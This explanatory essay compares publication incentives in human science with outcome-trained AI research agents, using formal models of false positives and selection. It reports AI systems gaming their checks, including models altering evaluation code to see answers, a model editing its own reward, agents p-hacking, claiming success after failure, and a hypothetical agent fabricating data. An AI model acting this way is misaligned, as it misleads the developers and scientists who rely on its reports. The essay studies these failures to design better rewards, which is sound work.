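# Publication and funding incentives in human science as a guide to AI researchers rewarded for results

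## Two kinds of researcher rewarded for results

Academic scientists win jobs, promotions and grants largely by publishing papers, and journals prefer positive, new results. Many published findings, especially in psychology and medicine, have failed when other scientists retested them, and critics put much of the blame on these incentives. AI developers are now building research agents, AI systems that plan, run and write up research over many steps with little human help, and they often train and score these agents on their results. If rewarding results made part of the human literature unreliable, that history might help predict how research agents will go wrong. The reforms scientists have tried might also suggest better ways to reward agents.

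### How academic science pays

A university cannot directly observe whether a scientist's work is true or important, so hiring and promotion committees look at what they can count: papers, the standing of the journals that published them, citations (references in later papers) and grant money. The first team to publish a discovery also gets most of the credit, so scientists benefit from working fast and gain little for their careers by repeating somebody else's experiment.

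Peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before publication, is the main way scientific work gains recognition, according to *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026). The paper argues that recognition tends over time to follow what is correct if a proof or a decisive experiment can settle disputes. But when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them, reviewers fall back on signals that are quick to assess, such as a small gain on a standard test or an air of technical depth, and researchers whose careers depend on those signals learn to supply them. This is a stylised model, and it leaves open how many fields have this problem.

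The signals favour a positive result (an effect exists) over a null result (no detectable effect). *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an essay on machine learning in science, calls publishing a negative result nearly impossible, and adds that scientists gain little by debunking a faulty study and lose little by publishing one. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz points out that researchers also have an incentive to publish results that differ from the existing literature. But *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals, in which highly novel proposals got lower scores. The safest finding to offer is therefore one that is new but still easy to recognise as good.

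### A small study that goes wrong

These rewards can distort research without anybody telling an outright lie. Suppose a psychologist wonders whether chewing gum during a lesson improves memory, and that in fact it has no effect. She recruits 100 students, gives gum to half of them and tests everyone the next day. She compares the two groups' average scores and gets a p-value of 0.40, which means that if gum had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 40% of the time. By convention a result counts as statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so journals are unlikely to publish hers.

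That comparison was one *specification*: one complete set of analysis choices, covering the sample, the variables, the statistical model and the test. She tries others. She drops the students who slept badly, then counts only the harder questions, then adjusts for earlier grades. The eighth specification gives a p-value of 0.03, and she writes that one up. This is *p-hacking*, trying several specifications or stopping rules and keeping one that gives a statistically significant result. (A stopping rule fixes when to quit collecting data. She could equally have added ten students at a time until the p-value dipped.)

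Her paper now contains a *false positive*, a reported effect that does not exist. When there is no effect to find, even a single honest test at the usual threshold produces a false positive one time in twenty, and each further specification adds another chance of one.

She had also measured mood and attention, found no difference in either, and left both out of the paper. This is *selective reporting*, which means reporting some results and leaving out others because of what they showed. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published studies, counts selective reporting as a p-hacking technique. The two often occur together, but a researcher can do either alone.

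Meanwhile four other laboratories have run the gum experiment, found nothing and moved on. *Publication bias* is the tendency of scientists to write up and publish positive results more often than null ones. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social-science experiments by Franco and colleagues, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up. Much of the filtering therefore happens when researchers decide what to write up, before an editor sees anything.

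A sceptical colleague has two ways to check the gum paper. *Reproduction* means running the original analysis again on the original data. The colleague may not be able to get the data. The essay on AI as a tool cites a count of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% did not. If the psychologist does share her files, the colleague will get 0.03 again, because her arithmetic was correct. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new data or a fresh run of the experiment, and with 100 new students the gum effect will probably vanish. Interpreting that result would still take judgement. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, regards a failed reproduction as a fairly plain defect but thinks replication rates are much harder to interpret as a measure of whether a claim is true.

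For over a decade, Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University produced popular findings about eating, such as the claim that larger plates make people overeat, before the work was discredited. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) opens with that story as a warning about research done with language models.

### How outcome training works

An *outcome reward* depends on the result a researcher reports or the score the work receives, not on how the researcher did the work. AI developers apply such rewards through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts.

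Mathematics gives the clearest example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one rule that checks the final answer to a maths problem and another that checks its format. Neither checks whether the reasoning is sound. DeepSeek's researchers chose simple rules because they had seen models learn to fool the neural networks that others use as graders.

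In a common version of the method, an attempt gains or loses according to how it compares with other attempts at the same task. If $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j .$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and two score 1 while six score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The basic form of the algorithm then makes every step of a successful attempt more probable, including steps that contributed nothing or involved cheating.

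Research is harder to score than mathematics. In *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of using agents in its own laboratory, the AI company Goodfire observes that a programmer can run a set of tests, but no such check exists for an experiment. Developers who want an outcome reward therefore have to pick a number that stands in for good research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for ways to improve the training of a small maths model, 256 ideas at a time. A second program turned each idea into code and ran it. The reward was the resulting accuracy on a set of maths problems, or zero if the code failed. Over 40 rounds the average reward rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round got no better.

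Results from a parallel task, training a small language model from scratch, suggest why. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas belonged to two simple types, and by the end 119 did. Si and colleagues suspect that ambitious ideas lost out because their code crashed more often. This shift looks like the caution of a scientist who sticks to publishable projects, and it involves no false positives. A less innocent problem arose during early development, when models several times altered the system so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers then changed the evaluation to prevent this.

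Sometimes the stand-in is only a forecast of a result. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated that running every proposal in a typical training setup would cost over $16 million, so they rewarded a model for gains that a second language model predicted. This kind of training comes to favour proposals that the predictor overrates, so they regularly ran some of the top-rated proposals for real. When they did not update the predictor's records, its rankings eventually became worse than random.

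Some developers train research agents on more than their results. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave their agent eight attempts at each task, and an AI judge inspected the code and full record of each attempt. The judge scored how well the result matched the original figure, whether the experiment tested what the original paper described, and whether the agent had acted with integrity. The comparison with academic science applies less directly to such an agent.

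Suppose an agent is given the same gum data and earns one point for any report with a p-value below 0.05. It can run 500 specifications in the time the psychologist took to run eight. It can also write a script that invents data for 100 more students to get the p-value it needs. Either method earns the point. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, observes that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes of this sort. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had to guard against a simple one. Their agent wrote test problems for other AI systems, and a low score for those systems counted as success, so the agent could have succeeded by writing impossible problems. By the same definition, the psychologist was reward hacking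 too, because she met the journal's threshold without producing the knowledge about gum that it was meant to encourage.

### Where the comparison comes from

AI researchers have long used examples from human institutions to explain reward hacking. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes both universities that reject their best applicants to look selective and a computer-controlled boat that circles for points and never finishes its race.

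The AI company Anthropic made the link to scientists in particular in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (June 2024), an article about models that tamper with their own rewards. It opens with teachers who teach to the test and academics under "publish or perish" who turn out "large numbers of low-quality papers to advance their careers", then turns to AI models trained under misaligned incentives. The article uses the academics as an illustration and offers no evidence about them, and its experiment did not involve science. Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then worse behavior, and gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without that training never did in 100,000.

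Later writers have taken the comparison more literally. Goodfire describes its agents as "p-hacking" when they emphasized the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, call selective reporting "endemic to human science" and warn that agents could amplify it "by orders of magnitude". Liu and colleagues describe "a familiar incentive problem with a new production technology", and in their mathematical model of authors and reviewers, humans and machines can adopt the same strategies.

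These writers do not all have the same mechanism in mind. Chauhan warns that AI could turn publication bias from a "slow epistemic tax" into a fast failure, because a model that learns from a literature with too few null results ends up with a distorted estimate of how often hypotheses succeed. This can happen even if the model isn't rewarded for results.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) draws on theories of crime rather than the study of science, and it borrows more carefully. It applies these theories to reward hacking as "sources of hypotheses" and does not claim that machines are offenders.

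### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make the comparison often run three claims together:

1. *Same cause.* A reward for results produces the same failure in research agents as in scientists.
2. *Same forms.* When agents fail, they p-hack, report selectively and oversell, much as people do.
3. *Same remedies.* What protects human research from these failures will protect agents' research.

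Testing whether rewarding results causes bad research practice requires changing the reward while holding everything else constant. One could train two copies of a model on the same research tasks, reward one for significant results and the other for sound method, and count the false positives each reports on data where the truth is known. Watching one agent p-hack is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have copied the habit from published papers, followed a leading instruction, or judged the evidence poorly. Goodfire leans towards poor judgement as the explanation for much of what it saw, and expects many of the bad habits to fade as models improve.

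Some agents also behave better than people expect. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which seven of eleven people asked had predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. Reviewers checked the agents' code and raw output and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with marketable claims but replaced them with negative findings. This suggests that such misconduct is not automatic, though two case studies are too few to show how often it occurs. Some collaborators also thought that settling on a negative result too early was itself close to reward hacking.

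Testing the claim about forms requires going through the complete records of many agents' work, sorting the failures, and comparing them with the known failings of human scientists. Some match well. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes models that reported success after clear failures and called their work the first of its kind regardless of what it contained. Transparent Replications calls the human version "Importance Hacking", which means inflating the value of a finding so that a journal will take it. A model that rewrites its own reward is a poor match for human scientists, and Anthropic went outside academia for a comparison, likening it to an employee who breaks into the payroll system. A reviewer who knows only the human failings may therefore look in the wrong place.

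The useful evidence about a safeguard comes from running the same agents with and without it, then measuring false positives by replication or by a *hold-out test*, an evaluation on data kept from the researcher until the work is finished. Opinion is divided about *preregistration*, the time-stamped recording of hypotheses and the analysis plan before the results are seen. Bisht and colleagues think it would be easier for agents than for people, because a research program can file its hypothesis automatically before each experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* argues that existing safeguards do not transfer easily to language models. One difficulty is that a time stamp proves little if the researcher could already have run the whole study in private with almost no effort.

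Researchers disagree about how well the remedies work even on people, which makes their results on AI agents harder to interpret. Maziarz argues that scientists who want novelty can preregister designs that differ from everyone else's, and so fill a literature with careful studies that contradict one another. Hullman doubts that preregistration or replicability reliably identifies good science even among people. If preregistration fails on agents, the fault may therefore lie with preregistration rather than the agents. A remedy can also work on errors with quite different causes. A replication with 100 new students will expose the false gum effect whether it came from ambition, imitation or a bug in the code.

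## What formal models predict when results are rewarded

The psychologist in the gum experiment raised her own chance of a false positive. How much such behaviour harms a whole literature also depends on other factors, such as how many of the tested hypotheses were true. Statisticians, economists and evolutionary theorists have built models that quantify this harm. Each result rests on a few assumptions, some of which fit AI training much better than others.

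### How many positive findings are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived a formula for the share of positive findings that are true. Let $R$ be the number of true hypotheses that a field tests for every false one. Let $1-\beta$ be a study's *power*, its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that a study of a non-existent effect comes out positive anyway. For every false hypothesis, the field then collects $\alpha$ false positives on average. The $R$ true hypotheses that go with it yield $(1-\beta)R$ true positives. The true share of all positives, or positive predictive value, is therefore

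$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}.$$

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so $R$ is 1/9. At 80% power, researchers detect 80 of the true effects. At the usual 5% threshold, they also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. That makes 125 positive findings, of which 64% are true. The other 36% are false even though nobody p-hacked, because false hypotheses outnumber true ones nine to one.

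If each hypothesis instead gets ten independent tries and is published when any of them works, a false hypothesis passes at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%, giving roughly 361 false positives. Almost all of the 100 true effects are also detected, but the share of published findings that are true falls to about 22%. Ioannidis had in mind ten separate teams working on one question, none of which has to do anything wrong. The arithmetic is the same for one researcher who makes ten tries and reports the one that worked.

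The 40% figure assumes the ten analyses are independent. Ten analyses of the same 100 students share most of their data and tend to agree, so they are less likely to produce a false positive than ten fresh experiments. For p-hacking on a single dataset, 40% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Ioannidis covers other kinds of distortion with a bias term $u$, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. In the example, with one try per hypothesis, setting $u$ to 10% lowers the share of positive results that are true from 64% to 39%.

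The claim in the paper's title depends on the inputs as much as on the formula. Ioannidis estimated that a positive result is true about 85% of the time when it comes from a large, well-run clinical trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, compared with about 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique with the same title, agreed that false claims are more common than many people think but called the proof partly circular, because under the model even good studies can supply only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formula works for any threshold, with or without bias, and that the original examples ranged in credibility from 0.1% to 85%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses a more basic simplification, the division of hypotheses into true and false. Real effects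 come in all sizes, and a tiny one is hard to classify as either.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, accepted the framework but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In the example, if a finding counts only when two independent studies are both positive, 64 true effects and only about two false ones pass, so 97% of the findings are true. But this assumes that the second study is honest. If both teams take ten tries, about 145 false findings pass and only 41% of the findings are true.

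### The same arithmetic as a training reward

Suppose a developer gives a research agent one point for every positive report. The agent sometimes stops at the first null result and sometimes searches until it gets a positive one, up to ten tries. When there is no effect, it earns an average of 0.05 points if it stops and 0.40 if it searches. When the effect is real, it averages 0.80 if it stops and almost 1 if it searches. Searching earns more in both cases, so the agent can choose it without knowing whether the effect is real.

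If the agent stops in half its attempts at a false hypothesis and searches in the other half, the average score is 0.225. The searching attempts score 0.175 above that on average and the stopping attempts 0.175 below it, so outcome training makes searching more likely. A complete switch to searching raises the average reward over all 1,000 hypotheses from 0.125 to 0.46, so on the developer's reward chart the agent would seem to have become almost four times better at research. Meanwhile, the share of its positive reports that are true falls from 64% to 22%.

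The result holds only if each try uses few resources. After a null result, one more try at a false hypothesis is worth 0.05 points, so searching is worthwhile only while a try uses resources worth less than that, and an agent uses almost none. A developer could discourage repeated tries by deducting points for computing time, or for findings that fail to replicate if that penalty were large and frequent enough.

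It also matters that the developer rewards positive results. If the developer instead knows the truth and rewards correct conclusions, stopping earns 0.95 on a false hypothesis and searching earns only 0.60. Across the whole set, stopping earns 0.94 and searching 0.64. Both schemes reward outcomes, but only rewarding positive results favours p-hacking. Rewarding correct conclusions in this way requires the developer to know the answer in advance, which is possible for exercises but not for new research questions.

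### Why the best score is too high

Many research agents aim for a high benchmark score instead of a low p-value, and picking the best of many results inflates benchmark scores too. An agent might test 16 methods, each on its own random sample of 100 questions. If every method would answer exactly 70% of questions correctly in the long run, luck alone would make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning method would score about 78%. With only four methods, the winner would score about 75%. Even if the agent reports the winning score accurately, it can mislead readers about how good the method is.

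Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it is worst when the options are equally good. In James Smith and Robert Winkler's original illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three worthless options appears 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler reaffirmed this in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after finding an error in some of their simulated figures.

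If the methods do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. With true differences of standard deviation $s$ and measurement noise of standard deviation $e$, the real part is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

Suppose the 16 methods' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points. The winner's score will then be about 8.8 points above the average, but only 16% of that lead, or 1.4 points, will remain when somebody retests the method.

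Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in systems that improve themselves. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. They also checked accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. The loop's final score overstated its accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The formal model's average prediction of the gap for the first accepted rewrites was close to the observed value (9.0 against 9.1 points with 16 items), but it missed by several points in individual settings.

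Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. Keeping only the changes that appear to help is especially misleading when most candidates are bad. For example, a change that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise will still appear to help about one time in six, and in those cases the apparent improvement will be about half a standard deviation. A journal that prints only positive results distorts its literature in the same way.

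Hu and Tang also found the problem in existing tools. On one task, GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, reported an improvement of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. These loops involved no retraining and no career incentives, because the overstatement requires only noise, several candidates and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Laboratories that copy success

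Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, asked whether bad methods could spread through science even if every scientist were honest. They simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish. Each laboratory has a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for rigour, and a power $W$, its chance of detecting a true effect. Careful work is slow, so in each round a laboratory starts a new study with probability

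$$h = 1 - 0.2\,\log_{10} e.$$

Careful work also prevents false positives, which occur at the rate

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}.$$

One new hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories always manage to publish positive results on new hypotheses and never publish negative ones. At a power of 0.8, these rules give the following output:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study in a round | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are true |
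|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 64% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 31% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 12% |

The simulation starts with every laboratory at effort 75. After each round, one laboratory closes, usually an old one. The program then picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a successor, which inherits its methods with small random changes. The successors represent students who start their own laboratories and outsiders who copy a famous group. No laboratory cheats or decides to change its methods.

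When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and ran the simulation for a million rounds, effort fell to its minimum and false findings came to dominate. When they fixed effort and let power change instead, laboratories evolved until every test came out positive. Careless laboratories leave more successors because each publishes more than eight times as many papers as a careful one, as the table shows.

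The next version of the model added replication on terms that should have favoured careful work. Laboratories could always publish a replication, for half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. The average careful laboratory could now do better than the average careless one, but a few careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the highest total credit. The simulation picks the top scorer out of ten to found each new laboratory, so these lucky laboratories kept producing successors.

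Ordinary outcome training for AI differs from that last step because it weights every attempt by its distance from the average. A rare penalty of 100 points would therefore count in full, and replication could deter carelessness even though it failed to in the simulation. The simulation more closely matches methods that keep only the best of several candidates, such as the self-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied, or a developer who trains several agents and releases the top scorer.

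For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement, even though methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. This fits their argument but, as they acknowledge, does not establish it, since researchers might also have kept running small studies out of habit or lack of money.

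### When careful work can survive

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, got a milder result by changing one assumption. In the earlier simulation, effort only helps a laboratory reject false hypotheses, which reduces the number of papers it publishes. In their model, effort also helps it choose which hypotheses to test. In their main example, a laboratory that reads widely and works out its theory before experimenting picks true hypotheses up to 25% of the time, compared with 1% for one that makes no effort.

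Careful science can then sustain itself. A laboratory that becomes slightly less careful picks worse hypotheses but still tests them well enough to find that they are false, so it publishes less. This works only if good hypotheses take effort to find. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every laboratory a 25% success rate without any effort, bad science took over as before. Replication alone did not prevent the decline in their model either, though it often helped when combined with theory. Careful science also requires good methods. In one version of the model without replication, it was stable only if the most careful laboratories could get their false-positive rate down to 8% or less.

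Bad science is also stable in this model, so a field can end up in either state depending on where it starts. The protection also depends on laboratories changing in small steps. By the paper's equations, a careful laboratory in the main example gets a positive result from at most about 28% of its studies, while one that made no effort and declared every hypothesis true would get one from 100%. Careful laboratories don't reach that strategy because they change gradually. An agent in training, however, can try something completely different in a single attempt, such as inventing its data, and the algorithm will reinforce it if it scores well.

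Liu and colleagues also find two stable states, in a model from November 2026 in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors either explore or write whatever is most likely to be accepted. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. In the paper's example, acceptance adds 1 point, exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and quick reviewers do the reverse. Under careful review, an explorer therefore averages 0.45 points and an acceptance-oriented author 0.35. Under quick review, the averages are 0.25 and 0.55.

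Authors switch to safe work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Safe papers are easier to produce, so reviewers face more work as their number grows, and they switch to quick review once more than half of authors choose safe work. Each change encourages the other, and the community settles into either exploratory work with careful review or safe work with quick review. It accepts the same number of papers in both states, but if an accepted safe paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value produced per submission is 0.65 with careful review and 0.39 with quick review.

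Faster production can eliminate the careful state. If safe authors can submit two papers in the time an explorer needs for one, they earn 0.70 even when every reviewer is careful, while the explorer earns 0.45. This is the part of the model most obviously relevant to AI-written research. To return to the careful state in the example, an institution has to guarantee careful review for more than 75% of submissions or give reviewers more than 0.2 points for care. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts long enough for the new habits to sustain each other.

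Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and the conclusion about lost value depends on how much safe papers are worth relative to exploratory ones. If safe papers were worth 1.2 times as much, the "bad" state would be the better one, even though behaviour would be the same. The feedback disappears if easy production does not add to reviewers' workload, for instance if reviewing capacity grows with submissions.

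### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists have a different explanation for why rewards damage quality, which assumes that people anticipate the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. Suppose the contractor receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for speed, and an hour spent on care is as tiring as an hour spent on speed. Care earns nothing extra, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. Any bonus for speed therefore ruins the job if a house built without care is worthless.

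The best contract in this case is a fixed wage with no bonus. Older theories could explain low bonuses by workers' dislike of risky pay, but this result holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. It assumes that care and speed compete for the same hours, that the job is worth nothing without care, and that the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A fixed wage would be useless for a contractor who did nothing without a bonus. If care and speed helped each other, a bonus for speed could improve both.

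The parallel with science is easy to see, with papers in the place of speed and sound methods in the place of care. You and colleagues apply the same idea to peer review. A researcher divides one unit of effort between truth, $e$, and appearances, $1-e$. Reviewers properly check a share $q$ of papers, and $\gamma$ is the return on appearances when they do not check. The researcher maximises

$$f(e) + (1-q)\,\gamma\,(1-e),$$

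where $f(e)$ is the return on seeking the truth, which grows more slowly as effort increases. The best choice satisfies $f'(e) = (1-q)\gamma$, so effort on truth falls as checking becomes scarce. If $(1-q)\gamma$ is at least $f'(0)$, it falls to zero.

For example, take $f(e) = e - e^2/2$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. A researcher who expects reviewers to check every paper devotes all effort to truth. If reviewers check half of all papers, the share of effort devoted to truth falls to a quarter, and if they check a third, it falls to zero. A field's good reputation offers no protection, as You and colleagues point out, because the condition for collapse does not depend on the field's past reliability. The model leaves out intrinsic motives for honesty, such as shame at publishing nonsense, which might make effort fall more gradually.

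A developer cannot copy the fixed wage directly, because if every attempt receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The closest equivalent is not to reinforce results at all, leaving the agent's research habits as earlier training made them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job to different workers, which carries over more easily. A developer might reward one agent for proposing promising methods and have another, whose reward does not depend on what it finds, judge the evidence.

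### Three routes from reward to conduct

The models describe three different ways for a reward to change behaviour.

- *Anticipation.* A person knows what will be rewarded and acts accordingly. The contractor and You and colleagues' researcher both do this.
- *Selection.* Researchers keep their habits, but those whose habits produce more papers get the jobs and train the next generation. The laboratory simulations work this way.
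- *Reinforcement.* Outcome training strengthens whatever a model did in its high-scoring attempts.

Selection is the closest analogue of reinforcement. In both, behaviour varies, some versions score better, and those versions become more common. Neither requires anyone to want a false positive. Smaldino and McElreath's central argument therefore applies to outcome training better than the contractor's calculation does, even though what spreads in training is a habit inside one model rather than a laboratory.

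Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the model has already tried, so an agent that never p-hacks during training will not learn to do it from the reward. A person, by contrast, can anticipate that p-hacking would be rewarded without ever having done it. In practice, an agent trained on human papers may well p-hack occasionally, and the example above shows how quickly the reward would then favour it.

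Training might eventually produce anticipation of reward as well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay about what training leads AI systems to pursue, argues that many different motives produce the behaviour that reinforcement favours. An agent that reports only positive results might be following a narrow habit, or it might be trying to get a high score. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents pursuing reward as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads directly to high-scoring behaviour. Varied training could also favour it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a general habit such as reasoning about the reward can prevail over narrow ones if learning on one task carries over to others.

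These are theoretical arguments, and the follow-up essay *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the framework leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives. Still, whether an agent pursues reward or follows a trained habit would matter in practice. If a developer announces that experts will try to replicate a tenth of an agent's findings, an agent that pursues reward may become more careful as soon as it reads the announcement. An agent trained into the habit of searching until it gets a positive result will probably continue as before, unless the replication results feed back into its training.

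## What happened in human science, and how much incentives explain

Researchers have strong evidence that many published findings in psychology, medicine and the social sciences are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about why. Surveys, audits and replication projects document what went wrong, but only a few studies compare scientists who faced different rewards. Those studies matter most for predicting how AI research agents will behave, because the prediction assumes that rewards caused the problems in human science.

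### How much flexible analysis can do

A scientist can produce a false positive by trying only a few specifications. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated an experiment with 20 people in each group and no real effect. They allowed the researcher up to four common kinds of freedom and counted how many of 15,000 runs gave at least one significant analysis.

| Freedom | Runs with a false positive |
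|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two related outcome measures, tested separately and combined | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Three experimental groups, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran an experiment and used it to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates. Among the 20 students in the analysis, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger after an adjustment for their fathers' ages, with a p-value of 0.04. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33. The data were genuine, but the first write-up left out a third group, which had heard a children's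 song, and did not mention that the experimenters had looked at the results after every ten or so students.

Simmons and colleagues did not think most scientists did this in bad faith. Many choices in an analysis have several defensible answers. In about 30 psychology articles, for example, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from one second to five. Someone who wants a significant result will tend to sincerely believe that whichever cut-off produces it is the right one. Scientists can want that result because it would help their careers, but also because they are attached to a theory.

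The simulations don't show how often scientists use this freedom. A 2012 paper reported an anonymous survey in which 2,155 psychologists at major American universities answered questions about ten questionable research practices. The researchers told some respondents that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation to charity. A formula estimated truthfulness from respondents' own answers and their guesses about colleagues. In that group, 67% admitted leaving some outcome measures out of a paper, 58% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance, 50% admitted reporting only the studies that "worked", and 1.7% admitted falsifying data. Of those in the group who finished the survey, 94% admitted at least one practice.

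These figures count anyone who had used a practice even once. When the team gave 133 conference attendees a finer scale, 64% of the admissions were "once or twice". But some people probably concealed the worst practices. The promise of a donation hardly changed admissions of practices that psychologists thought acceptable, but it raised admissions of stopping data collection early from 16% to 23%. It also appeared to raise admissions of falsification from 0.6% to 1.7%, though so few people admitted this that the increase could be due to chance.

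Most respondents thought the practices they admitted to were defensible. Their average rating was 1.7 on a scale from 0 (not defensible) to 2 (defensible). This makes the practices harder to explain by temptation alone, since people who think a practice is legitimate may not need a reward to adopt it.

In a 2022 survey of 6,813 academics in the Netherlands by Gopalakrishna and colleagues, about half reported frequently engaging in at least one of 11 questionable practices over the previous three years. Those who felt more pressure to publish were somewhat more likely to do so. This links incentives directly to conduct, but it is weak evidence that pressure caused the conduct, because people who cut corners may blame the pressure afterwards.

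### What the published record leaves out

Auditors don't have to rely on confessions if they have a list of studies kept independently of the journals. Franco and colleagues, whose figures on unpublished null results appear in the first section, traced 221 experiments using the records of an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass peer review. All the proposals had passed the same review, so poor quality probably doesn't explain why the null results went unpublished. They also wrote to scientists who had never written up their null results. More than half of those who gave detailed answers said they had dropped the project because they thought a null result had no chance of publication.

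Drug regulators have an even better list, because a company that wants approval must submit its trials whatever the results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were reported as not positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

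Publication bias therefore accounted for twice as many of the missing failures as misleading write-ups did. The distortion has since shrunk. Journals overstated the average effect of older antidepressants by 0.10 standard deviations and that of newer ones by 0.05 (0.29 in the journals, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's files).

Without such a list, auditors can look for odd patterns in the published numbers. P-values from honest research should not pile up on one side of 0.05, since the threshold is only a convention. In a 2016 paper, Brodeur and colleagues examined about 50,000 tests from leading economics journals and found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05 (recounted in *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022). The pattern could come from authors who adjust their specifications or from journals that reject results just short of significance.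 In 2021 Brodeur and colleagues separated the two by looking at manuscripts as first submitted. The excess was already there, so authors were responsible for some of it, but reviewers also gave better recommendations to papers with results just inside the significance threshold.

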